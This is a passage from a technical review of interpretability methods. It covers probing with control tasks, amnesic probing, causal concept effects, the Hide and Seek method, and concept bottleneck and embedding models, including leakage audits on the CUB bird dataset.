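The large probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real labels, but it is far better at memorising. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps the probe predict both kinds of label.

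A probe's high score on random labels comes partly from the activations. Each word always gets the same random label, so activations that identify the word also carry information about its label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations cannot carry information about a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how compactly they allow the labels to be encoded, which penalises memorisation without the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

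Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

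A selective probe is better evidence that a concept is decodable. It still leaves open whether the network does anything with the concept.

### Concepts that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then checked whether a probe could still find the property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the property "tense", they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help the networks choose among the three answers, because it never varied. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

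Probes for tense did about equally well after past-tense training and ordinary training. For one type of network, their accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the tense information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still better than guessing.

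Ravichander and colleagues found the same result in an artificial task that involved no grammar. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

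Ravichander and colleagues conclude that "a negative result here can be more meaningful than a positive one". Even if clocks can be read from a scene classifier's activations, they may be a visible detail that the network kept but that was not needed to classify the scene.

### Removing a concept from the activations

A more direct test is to delete the concept from the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words from their context:

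1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the 768 activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on, by projecting the activations onto the space at right angles to them.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common label.
4. Pass the reduced activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

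Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection. Deleting any directions can harm the model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94%, because in this version of the test the input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
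|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity, such as a person | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The beginnings and ends of phrases are easy to decode from BERT's activations, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers and no longer use it at the end. Across the six properties, they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing a property hurt performance, though six properties are too few to establish much.

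The size of the damage is harder to interpret because it always rises with the number of directions removed, which ranges from 22 to 738. For grammatical relations, the procedure deleted all but 30 of the 768 directions, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. The detailed parts of speech give much stronger evidence, because the two kinds of deletion differed by 44 percentage points.

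*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. It found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for both grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech. The paper then tested two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average activations for that label to the average for all the others. LEACE also removes few directions, and is proven to leave no linear information about the property.

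| Property | Word accuracy after mean projection | After LEACE | After random removal (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 79.5% | 86.8% | 93.7–94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 65.4% | 71.0% | 93.9–94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 86.9% | 90.2% | 94.0–94.1% |

BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. Removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by roughly 7 to 15 points rather than 87. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its output, accuracy rose to about 97%, so the missing labels probably account for most of the drop.

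Many studies remove only the single direction a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this does not remove the concept. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, a new probe matched the original accuracy after the deletion, for example 0.988 against 0.987. The sofa example, in which two activations both signal a sofa, shows why. Deleting the one the probe reads disables that probe, but the other still carries the concept. Whether the network's output changes depends on which of the two its later layers use.

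Jiang then deleted directions until no linear probe could detect the concept. In two pretrained language models, this removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%. Some concepts that had looked unused were therefore essential. The concept was also easiest to decode several blocks after the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

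The same problem can affect TCAV. If the CAV points along one of the two activations and the class score depends only on the other, the sensitivity is zero even though the network uses the concept. All these deletion methods are also limited to removing what a linear probe can detect.

### Are the concepts harder to learn than the classes?

No comparable deletion experiment exists for the explanations of "bedroom". Ramaswamy and colleagues instead tested an assumption that seems to underlie those explanations. If a network recognises bathrooms by first detecting toilets, toilets should be at least as easy to learn as bathrooms.

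Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the images of Broden and CUB through a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting activations for each concept. They compared the average precision for these concepts with that for the classes of the networks being explained. Precision is the share of correct images among those that a classifier selects, and average precision combines the values for all possible cut-offs. Because precision depends on how common a concept is, they normalised it as if every concept and class occurred in 1 of 365 images for Broden, or 1 of 200 for CUB.

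| Concepts and classes | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at ten scenes and the five leading concepts that Interpretable Basis Decomposition gave for each. Of the 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they were used to explain, and every scene had at least one such concept. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five concepts were harder, with scores from 39.9% (toilet) down to 9.6% (screen door). For "water park" (38.3%), three of the five were easier, including roller coaster (73.0%). The researchers argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they call a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

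The low percentages look worse than they are, because a classifier's precision falls when the concept is rare. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the images with a concept and wrongly selects 2% of the others. Its precision is 91% if one image in five contains the concept, but only 10% if one in 365 does. Concepts can therefore have a median of 7.6% here even though the CAVs for some of the more common ones had high AUCs. Scene scores are normalised in the same way, however, so the normalisation does not explain the gap between scenes and concepts.

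Other differences may explain part of it. Normalising corrects for how rare a concept is in the test images, but not for how rare it is in the training images. Many Broden concepts have only a few dozen labelled images, while the scene classifier learned from thousands per class. Training on the scenes also adjusted every layer of the network, whereas each concept was learned by a linear classifier on fixed activations. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried activations from a network trained on Places365 and found no significant difference, so the choice of ImageNet is probably not the cause. But those activations were also fixed, and they came from a network trained to distinguish scenes.

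Wrong labels matter even more at such low base rates. If labels had the error rates that Wu and colleagues found for baldness in CelebA, and the base rate were 1 in 200, even a perfect detector scored against them would have a normalised average precision of only about 24%. The CUB attribute labels also contain many errors, so 2.3% probably understates how well the network can recognise the attributes. It would be fairer to compare concept and class classifiers trained on the same fixed activations, with equal numbers of images and checked labels.

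Even with perfect measurements, the inference would not be strictly valid, because a network can combine several unreliable clues. Suppose every bathroom has five particular fixtures and no other room has any of them. If the network detects each fixture correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote among the five is right 84% of the time, so the network can recognise bathrooms more accurately than it detects any single fixture.

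In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) defend a narrower version of the argument. They copy the layers that follow the activations and retrain the copy to detect the concept. They argue that if even this copy fails, the original layers cannot be using the concept, because their capacity to extract it is no greater. The choice of classifier affects the result. In a network that used captions written in the images to help distinguish dogs from cats, a linear classifier on the third layer could not recover how the captions related to the classes, but the retrained copy could.

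Only a weighted sum follows the last hidden layer of ResNet18, so a linear classifier is the right test there. But a failure in that layer is not evidence about earlier layers. The network could detect toilets halfway through, add the result to its evidence for "bathroom" and then discard the toilet signal. The low scores are therefore a good reason to doubt an explanation that relies on screen doors, but they do not refute it.

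### Changing the concept in the input

One can avoid the question of where a concept is stored by changing it in the input and watching the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

where E is the average over images and "do" means that someone sets the concept to that value and leaves everything else alone. Without "do", the formula would just compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that do not. In the bed-and-lamp example, this simple comparison gives 0.58 for lamps in set A, while the CaCE is 0, because adding a lamp to a photograph never changes the prediction.

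Goyal and colleagues tested the measure on images in which they could make the change exactly. In one experiment, a network distinguished horizontal from vertical bars, which were red or green. In another, the network distinguished bathrooms from showers in photographs, some of which had the same object pasted in. The researchers varied how strongly the colour or object was correlated with one class.

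| Concept | Frequency in the two classes | True effect | Simple comparison | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Colour of the bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

TCAV does not measure the size of an effect, so a score of 1.00 is compatible with an effect of 0.69, although Goyal and colleagues say that TCAV overestimates the effects. The failure is in the first row, because a network that does not use colour should score about 0.5. TCAV probably fails there because the CAV for a colour also points partly towards the orientation that usually goes with it, just as grass became part of the CAV for stripes.

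Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili report a more serious failure in their caption experiment. The training data contained no dogs captioned "cat", but moving the activations towards that caption raised the "dog" score for every image they tested. Kim and colleagues' own caption experiment had supported TCAV, so its reliability seems to depend on the network and the layer.

For most photographs, nobody can change a concept exactly. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from a compact code, and gave it the concept label as an extra input. They generated pairs of images, each pair from the same code but with different labels, and compared the classifier's outputs. In the four experiments in the table, the estimated effects were 0.02, 0.59, 0.15 and 0.65, all close to the true effects. A second version, which starts from a real image, recovered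 only about half of the larger effects.

For blond hair in CelebA, where the true effect is unknown, the method's estimates were similar to those from another image generator. But two generators trained on similar faces could share an error. If blond hair mostly occurs with make-up in the training images, both may add make-up when they add blond hair.

CaCE also depends on which images the average includes. Suppose a network predicts "bedroom" for any photograph that contains a bed or a wardrobe. Adding a bed changes the prediction only where there is no wardrobe. If 20% of the photographs contain a wardrobe, the CaCE of "bed" is 0.8, and if 70% do, it is 0.3. But unlike the weight for lamps, CaCE cannot be high for a concept that the network does not use.

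People can make such changes by hand more easily in text than in photographs. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid workers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only the opinion of the food, service, atmosphere or noise changed. A complaint about a rude waiter might become praise for a friendly one. This produced 15,089 texts, counting the originals, and five workers labelled each one. In 99% of cases, the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its aim.

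Running a classifier on both versions of a review measures the edit's actual effect on the prediction for that review. For a BERT classifier that predicts star ratings, changing the food from bad to good raised the prediction by 1.90 stars on average, while workers' ratings rose by 1.84. For service, the figures were 1.42 and 0.98, so the classifier gave service more weight than people did.

Abraham and colleagues judged explanation methods by how closely they predicted these effects, and found that a simple baseline did best overall. The baseline finds another real review with the desired combination of opinions and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. A method based on iterative nullspace projection matched the baseline at predicting the direction of the effects, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP did worse.

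The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV. The baseline has access to the change the worker made and to predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV has neither. TCAV was also designed to measure sensitivity, not to predict the difference between two outputs. But the baseline would still give a better answer to someone who wants to know how the model's output would change if a review praised the food.

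### Hiding the concept

Tokas and colleagues published the Hide and Seek method in October 2026. It needs no access to the network's activations and no images with concept labels. For the concept "smiling" and the class "male", the steps are:

1. Use SigLIP, a vision-language model, to turn a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling" into a vector.
2. Retrieve the 50 images from an unlabelled collection that match this vector best.
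3. Divide each image into patches and select those that match the vector unusually well, which is about 7% of them.
4. Hide the selected patches. The method tries seven ways of doing so, such as blurring them or filling them with black, and keeps the one that best removes the concept according to SigLIP.
5. Subtract the classifier's probability for "male" on the altered image from its probability on the original.

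If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the attribution for that image is 0.30. For a global explanation, the method averages the 50 attributions and divides the result by their standard deviation, to reduce the scores of concepts with noisy results. The global score therefore measures consistency as well as size. An average drop of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 2, while an average drop of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.30 scores 1. Tokas and colleagues advise users to compare the ranking of concepts rather than their scores.

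To obtain a ground truth, they blacked out the outlined region of each concept and averaged the change in probability over 100 images. The outlines for CelebA came from an existing annotated dataset, and those for COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, came from automatic segmentation. The table gives the rank correlation with this ground truth, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

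| Classifier | Hide and Seek, CelebA | TCAV, CelebA | Hide and Seek, COCO-Stuff | TCAV, COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.030 |
| ViT | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.342 | 0.085 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.257 | 0.117 |

Hide and Seek does better in every case, but it has an advantage because it works the same way as the ground-truth test. Both hide a region and record the change in probability, while TCAV measures the response to a small shift in the activations. Even with this advantage, the correlations on COCO-Stuff are only about 0.3.

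Tokas and colleagues answered this objection with another experiment. They added a coloured block to a share of the training images, with a different colour for each class, and trained a separate classifier for each share from 0% to 100%. The more often the block appeared, the more a classifier could rely on it instead of the real contents of the image, so the average attribution to real concepts should fall. For Hide and Seek, the correlation between the attributions and this expected decline was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. For TCAV, it was 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. This is good evidence that Hide and Seek's scores reflect how much a classifier relies on visible concepts in general. The experiment does not test whether the scores rank individual concepts correctly, which was the question in the first comparison.

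Masked images are also unlike anything in the training data. A black rectangle over the mouth might lower the probability of "male" because the image is unusual, even if the classifier doesn't use smiles. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this problem with black patches, and the choice among seven fillings is partly meant to reduce it, but their ground truth uses only black. A useful control would hide an equally large region elsewhere in the same image and subtract the effect, as amnesic probing does with random directions. Neither Hide and Seek nor the ground truth includes this control.

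Hiding a region to remove one concept also removes everything else in that region. Covering the mouth hides the smile but also any lipstick or moustache, which may matter more for "male". A concept without a location, such as lighting or happiness, cannot be hidden. CaCE can in principle deal with both problems if a generator can change only the concept in question.

### Which measures still need labels?

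Measuring whether a model uses a concept, rather than whether its activations correlate with the concept, still requires labels, and some causal measures require more labels than a probe does.

| Measure | What it tests | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a control task | Whether the concept is decodable | Concept labels for the training and test examples |
| Amnesic probing | Whether later layers use the concept | Concept labels, to find the directions to remove |
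| CaCE with an image generator | Whether changing the concept changes the output | Concept and class labels, to train the generator |
| CEBaB | Whether an explanation predicts the effect of an edit | Rewritten texts, and five sets of labels for each |
| Hide and Seek | Whether hiding the concept changes the output | The name of the concept and a collection of images |

Hide and Seek uses a vision-language model in place of concept labels, and its results depend on which model is used. When Tokas and colleagues used CLIP instead of SigLIP with the same settings, the correlation for ResNet18 on CelebA fell from 0.615 to 0.237, and the best settings for CLIP raised it only to 0.409. The results also depend on the image collection. With SigLIP, the correlation was 0.571 with images from another collection of faces and 0.463 with a third, whose tightly cropped pictures often leave out hats, necklaces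 and bald heads.

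## Does it help to build the labelled concepts into the model?

All the methods so far explain a network that learned its classes without concept labels. The alternative is to train a network to predict the labelled concepts first and then decide the class from them. A weighted sum like the 37-term one for "bedroom" would then be the classifier's actual rule instead of an approximation of it. We would know that the network uses its "bed" score, though that score might still measure something other than beds.

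### From image to concepts to class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this idea, which earlier systems for recognising faces and animals had used before ordinary networks overtook them. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. One part, g, turns an image into a score for each concept, and the other, f, turns those scores into a class:

image x → concept scores g(x) → class f(g(x))

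To convert an ordinary network, one resizes a layer so that it has one unit per concept and adds a penalty for wrong concept scores. The training images need labels for both the concepts and the class. New images need neither. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** train g to predict the concepts, and separately train f on the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** train g first, then train f on the scores that g produces.
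- **Joint:** train both at once, minimising (class error) + λ × (concept errors).

The joint model is an ordinary network when λ is near zero and behaves like the sequential model when λ is very large. The class labels can change the concept scores only in joint training.

They tested the models on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using 10 concepts that radiologists had recorded, such as bone spurs. The other was to distinguish the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset, using 112 of its attributes.

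| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% | 90.7%, with linear probes |

The bottleneck therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on birds and not at all on x-rays. The concepts were also easier to read from the bottleneck than from an ordinary network with probes.

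The main attraction is that a person can correct a predicted concept. If a radiologist sees that what the model scored as a bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the score, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

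Correcting a model's predicted concepts does not always help. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing them with the true concepts slightly increased the error, because the model's concept scores no longer matched their names well. Independent models gained most from a full set of corrections, since their second part, which predicts the class from the concepts, was trained on true concept labels.

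Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of background in training and a different one in testing. The ordinary network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. A concept such as "black wing" occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it.

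### A vector for each concept

A bottleneck can lose accuracy when the concept list leaves out something the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give the network more room by representing each concept as a vector instead of a single number. For every image, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes one vector for the concept being present, c⁺, and another for its being absent, c⁻. It then mixes them according to the predicted probability p that the concept is present:

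vector for the concept = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

The model predicts the class from these vectors, but the user sees only the probabilities. Suppose that for one photograph and the concept "white wing", c⁺ is (0.9, 0.2), c⁻ is (−0.5, 0.1) and p is 0.1. The mixture is (−0.36, 0.11). If a person corrects p to 1, the vector becomes (0.9, 0.2). During training, the method makes such corrections at random, with probability 0.25 for each concept, so that the model learns to respond to them.

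CEMs did well when the labels were incomplete. On a CelebA task with 256 classes and only six labelled concepts, the CEM was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. It also gained more from corrections than standard bottleneck models did, and a few wrong corrections harmed it less.

The drawback of that robustness is that a concept's vectors can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the vector for the wrong state of a concept carries information about the class. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so another species with white wings might have a c⁺ of (0.9, −0.7). The probability would be 1 for both birds, but the second number would distinguish them. The paper's plots show this kind of pattern, with the "has white wings" vectors for birds of the same species close together.

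### Why 0.83 can carry more than "present"

An ordinary bottleneck can do something similar with a single number. Suppose that all ravens and crows in a dataset have black wings, and a model gives "black wing" a score of 0.83 for every raven and 0.97 for every crow. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. But the class layer can use a cut-off of 0.9 to separate the two species perfectly, even though both have the same wing colour.

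This is leakage, and it undermines both the explanation and the corrections. The stated reason for "raven" would be a black wing, which crows have too. If a person sees that the wing is black and raises the score from 0.83 to 1, the model changes its answer from "raven", which was correct, to "crow".

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Write C for a concept's true label, Ĉ for the model's score or vector, D for the true label of another concept, and Y for the class:

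Task leakage: I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉ; D) > I(C; D)

In the example, the label "black wing" gives 0 bits of information about the species, while the score gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify it. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measure both kinds of leakage and describe task leakage as present in CEMs by design.

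Many newer designs try to reduce leakage, for instance by rounding the scores or separating the concepts before predicting them. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, compared ten designs on six desirable properties, including resistance to leakage and robustness to altered inputs, and found that none had all six.

### How well do true labels reproduce a bottleneck model?

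If a bottleneck model decides only from its concepts, a rule over the true concept labels should reproduce most of its decisions. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with their method, ELUDE, which fits labelled attributes first and unlabelled features afterwards. They applied it to a joint model that Koh and colleagues had trained on CUB and to an ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same birds.

The attribute labels reproduced 29.4% of the bottleneck model's predictions and 26.6% of the ordinary network's. The test used about 1,160 photographs, so the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, assuming the two results are independent. By this measure, the bottleneck model, which was built around the attributes, was hardly easier to explain with them than the ordinary network, which was trained without them.

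Eight unlabelled features raised the figure for the bottleneck model to over 80%, while the ordinary network needed 32 to come close to its maximum. Some groups of photographs with extreme values on these features showed only one species, such as the rock wren, which suggests that the concept scores contained information about species.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the ten most important attributes for each species in their rule with the ten most important in the model's own class layer. On average, the two lists shared two attributes, while random lists would share about one.

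The 29.4% does not mean that 70.6% of the model's decisions come from leakage. The rule could also miss decisions because it is a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, fitted on about 3,500 photographs of 200 species, with many errors in the labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the decimals in the model's scores, because Koh and colleagues had found that converting the scores to probabilities reduced accuracy. But accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 77.6%, which cannot account for most of the gap.

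### What the bird labels can support

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) starts with the labels. CUB's annotators labelled each photograph separately. To reduce errors, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the same labels. If most photographs of crows are labelled "black wing", all of them get that label, including any in which the wings are out of sight.

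These species-level labels agree with the original per-image labels on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that annotators were sure of raises this to just 84%. The labels differ because some parts are hidden, males and females of a species can look different, and some annotators marked features of parts that the photograph does not show. The 82% figure probably overstates how reliable the labels are, since most of the 112 attributes are absent from any one bird and even two careless sets of labels would often agree that an attribute is absent.

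A model whose predictions exactly matched what the annotators saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% under the species-level labels. The models in the audit reach about 95%, which is possible only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it. A network could even identify the species first and then look up its attributes, which would give perfect concept accuracy but reverse the supposed order of reasoning.

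Saralajew and colleagues then trained three kinds of classifier to identify a bird's species from the per-image concept labels, without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. The bottleneck model in the audit reached 72.6% and the CEM 76.9%.

The 8-point gap between this 37.5% and ELUDE's 29.4% has no particular meaning. The 37.5% is accuracy in predicting the true species, while the 29.4% is fidelity to one model's predictions. The two figures also come from different classifiers and different training images.

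Saralajew and colleagues do not treat 37.5% as an upper limit. Only one person labelled each photograph, and yes-or-no labels leave out legitimate detail, such as how curved a beak is. But if the models' accuracy came only from the named concepts, these limitations would have to account for about 35 percentage points.

### Four routes for class information

To find the extra information, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the species from the concept scores, from the scores rounded to yes or no, and from the CEM's internal vectors.

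| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | From internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

With per-image labels, 15 points of the CEM's accuracy come from information that is in its internal vectors but not in the scores a user sees. The ordinary CBM classifies from its scores alone, so its smaller accuracy gaps probably come from differences in how the two classifiers learned.

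Rounding the model's answers to yes or no makes almost no difference with species-level labels. A list of 112 yes-or-no answers is enough to identify a species, so a model that has recognised the bird can still encode the species in the rounded answers.

The scores themselves therefore contain a great deal of class information. The audit considers four design choices that could let it in.

| Design choice | How class information could enter | Restricted version |
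|---|---|---|
| Each feature covers most of the image | The score for "brown wing" can respond to the head or the background | Each feature covers one small patch |
| All concepts share one list of features | Features that identify a species can raise many scores together | Each concept has its own features |
| Scores depend on the size of the activations | Large activations raise many scores at once, whatever the concept | Scores depend only on direction |
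| Joint training | Class errors push the scores towards whatever separates the species | Train on the concept labels alone |

The third route follows from how a concept's score is calculated, which is by multiplying the length of the activation vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the image matches the concept, but the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in one CBM's scores. Holding both lengths constant left its concept accuracy at about 82% but reduced its species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

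The size of the image region mattered most in the main experiment. Saralajew and colleagues used networks called BagNets, in which each feature depends on one small square of the 224 × 224 image. A concept's score is its highest value over all the squares. They trained on species-level concept labels alone and then predicted the species from the resulting scores.

| Region behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
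|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Some of this fall comes from losing legitimate evidence, because nobody could judge the shape of a wing from 9 × 9 pixels. The drop from 72% to 43% is more informative, because concept accuracy falls by only about 5 points in that step. But a BagNet differs from a ResNet50 in more than patch size, and Saralajew and colleagues do not claim to separate the causes exactly.

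Joint training also had a clear effect. With 33-pixel patches, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The experiment does not support the idea that shared features let in class information, because using separate features for each concept increased species accuracy, from 65% to 72% with ResNet50. However, this increase may have occurred because shared features work badly when scores depend only on direction.

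Saralajew and colleagues point out that the fully restricted model, at 43%, carries about as much class information as the true labels, at 37.5%. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the 43% comes from training on species-level labels and the 37.5% from per-image labels. When the restricted model learns from per-image labels, its scores give 25%.

### The head as a stand-in

If a score depends on only a small patch of the image, that patch can be identified and checked. CUB marks the positions of parts such as the beak, belly and tail, so the audit measured how often a concept's strongest patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct part.

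| Part the concept refers to | Species-level training labels | Per-image training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A bird's head is often the best clue to its species. If every photograph of a species has the same labels, the head also predicts the colour of the belly and the pattern of the tail, so the model learns to predict those labels from the head. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because they vary within a species, but the problem remains for tails and legs, which are small and often partly hidden.

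The audit also blurred the part of the bird that each concept refers to and recorded how far the concept's score fell. For comparison, it blurred random areas and unrelated parts. The two models use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Range of scores | Fall after blurring the named part | After a random area | After an unrelated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 |
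| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

In the CEM, blurring the part that a concept names, such as the wing, lowered that concept's score barely more than blurring another part did. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the concept scores would see almost no reason for the change.

Probabilities close to 1 can hide a real response. A fall from 0.999 to 0.97, for example, cuts the odds from 999:1 to about 32:1. This might explain why the CEM's scores move so little, but a user who sees only the probabilities would still see little change.

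The restricted model responds to local evidence, but often to the wrong part. Blurring the head lowered the score by 0.755 for concepts about the head, but for concepts about other parts, blurring the corresponding part lowered it by only 0.135.

### Other tests of what the scores mean

CUB is a single dataset with unusual labels, so it matters whether other tests find similar problems. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) examined post-hoc bottleneck models, which use CAVs from an already trained network as the concept layer. For each bird photograph, they checked whether the labels listed the concept that contributed most to the predicted class. The labels listed that concept for 49% of all photographs and 55% of the correctly classified ones.

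These figures probably overstate the problem. A contribution is a score multiplied by a weight, and both can be negative. If "white throat" has a negative weight for a species and a negative score in the photograph, the absence of a white throat reasonably counts as evidence for the species. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their scores alone, the top concept was present in 84% of photographs.

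Their location test is harder to explain away. They marked the twelfth of the image where the top concept was most active and checked whether it contained the centre of the correct body part. It did in 13.3% of cases, compared with about 8% expected for a randomly placed region of the same size. When they marked half of the image, it did in 59% of cases, compared with 50% for a random half.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares six bottleneck models on CUB and two datasets with outlined object parts, Pascal-Part and PartImageNet. One measure is the share of a concept's heatmap that falls inside the labelled outline. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, that share was 26% to 40% on CUB, 11% to 17% on PartImageNet and 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part.

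Small parts make a low share likely, because an evenly spread heatmap scores only the fraction of the image that the part covers. The share also depends on the type of heatmap, and a variant called Guided Grad-CAM gave 53% to 68% on CUB. A test without heatmaps avoids both problems. When one attribute of a synthetic bird was replaced by another, the models recognised the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases. This would happen if they had memorised which attributes go together in each species.

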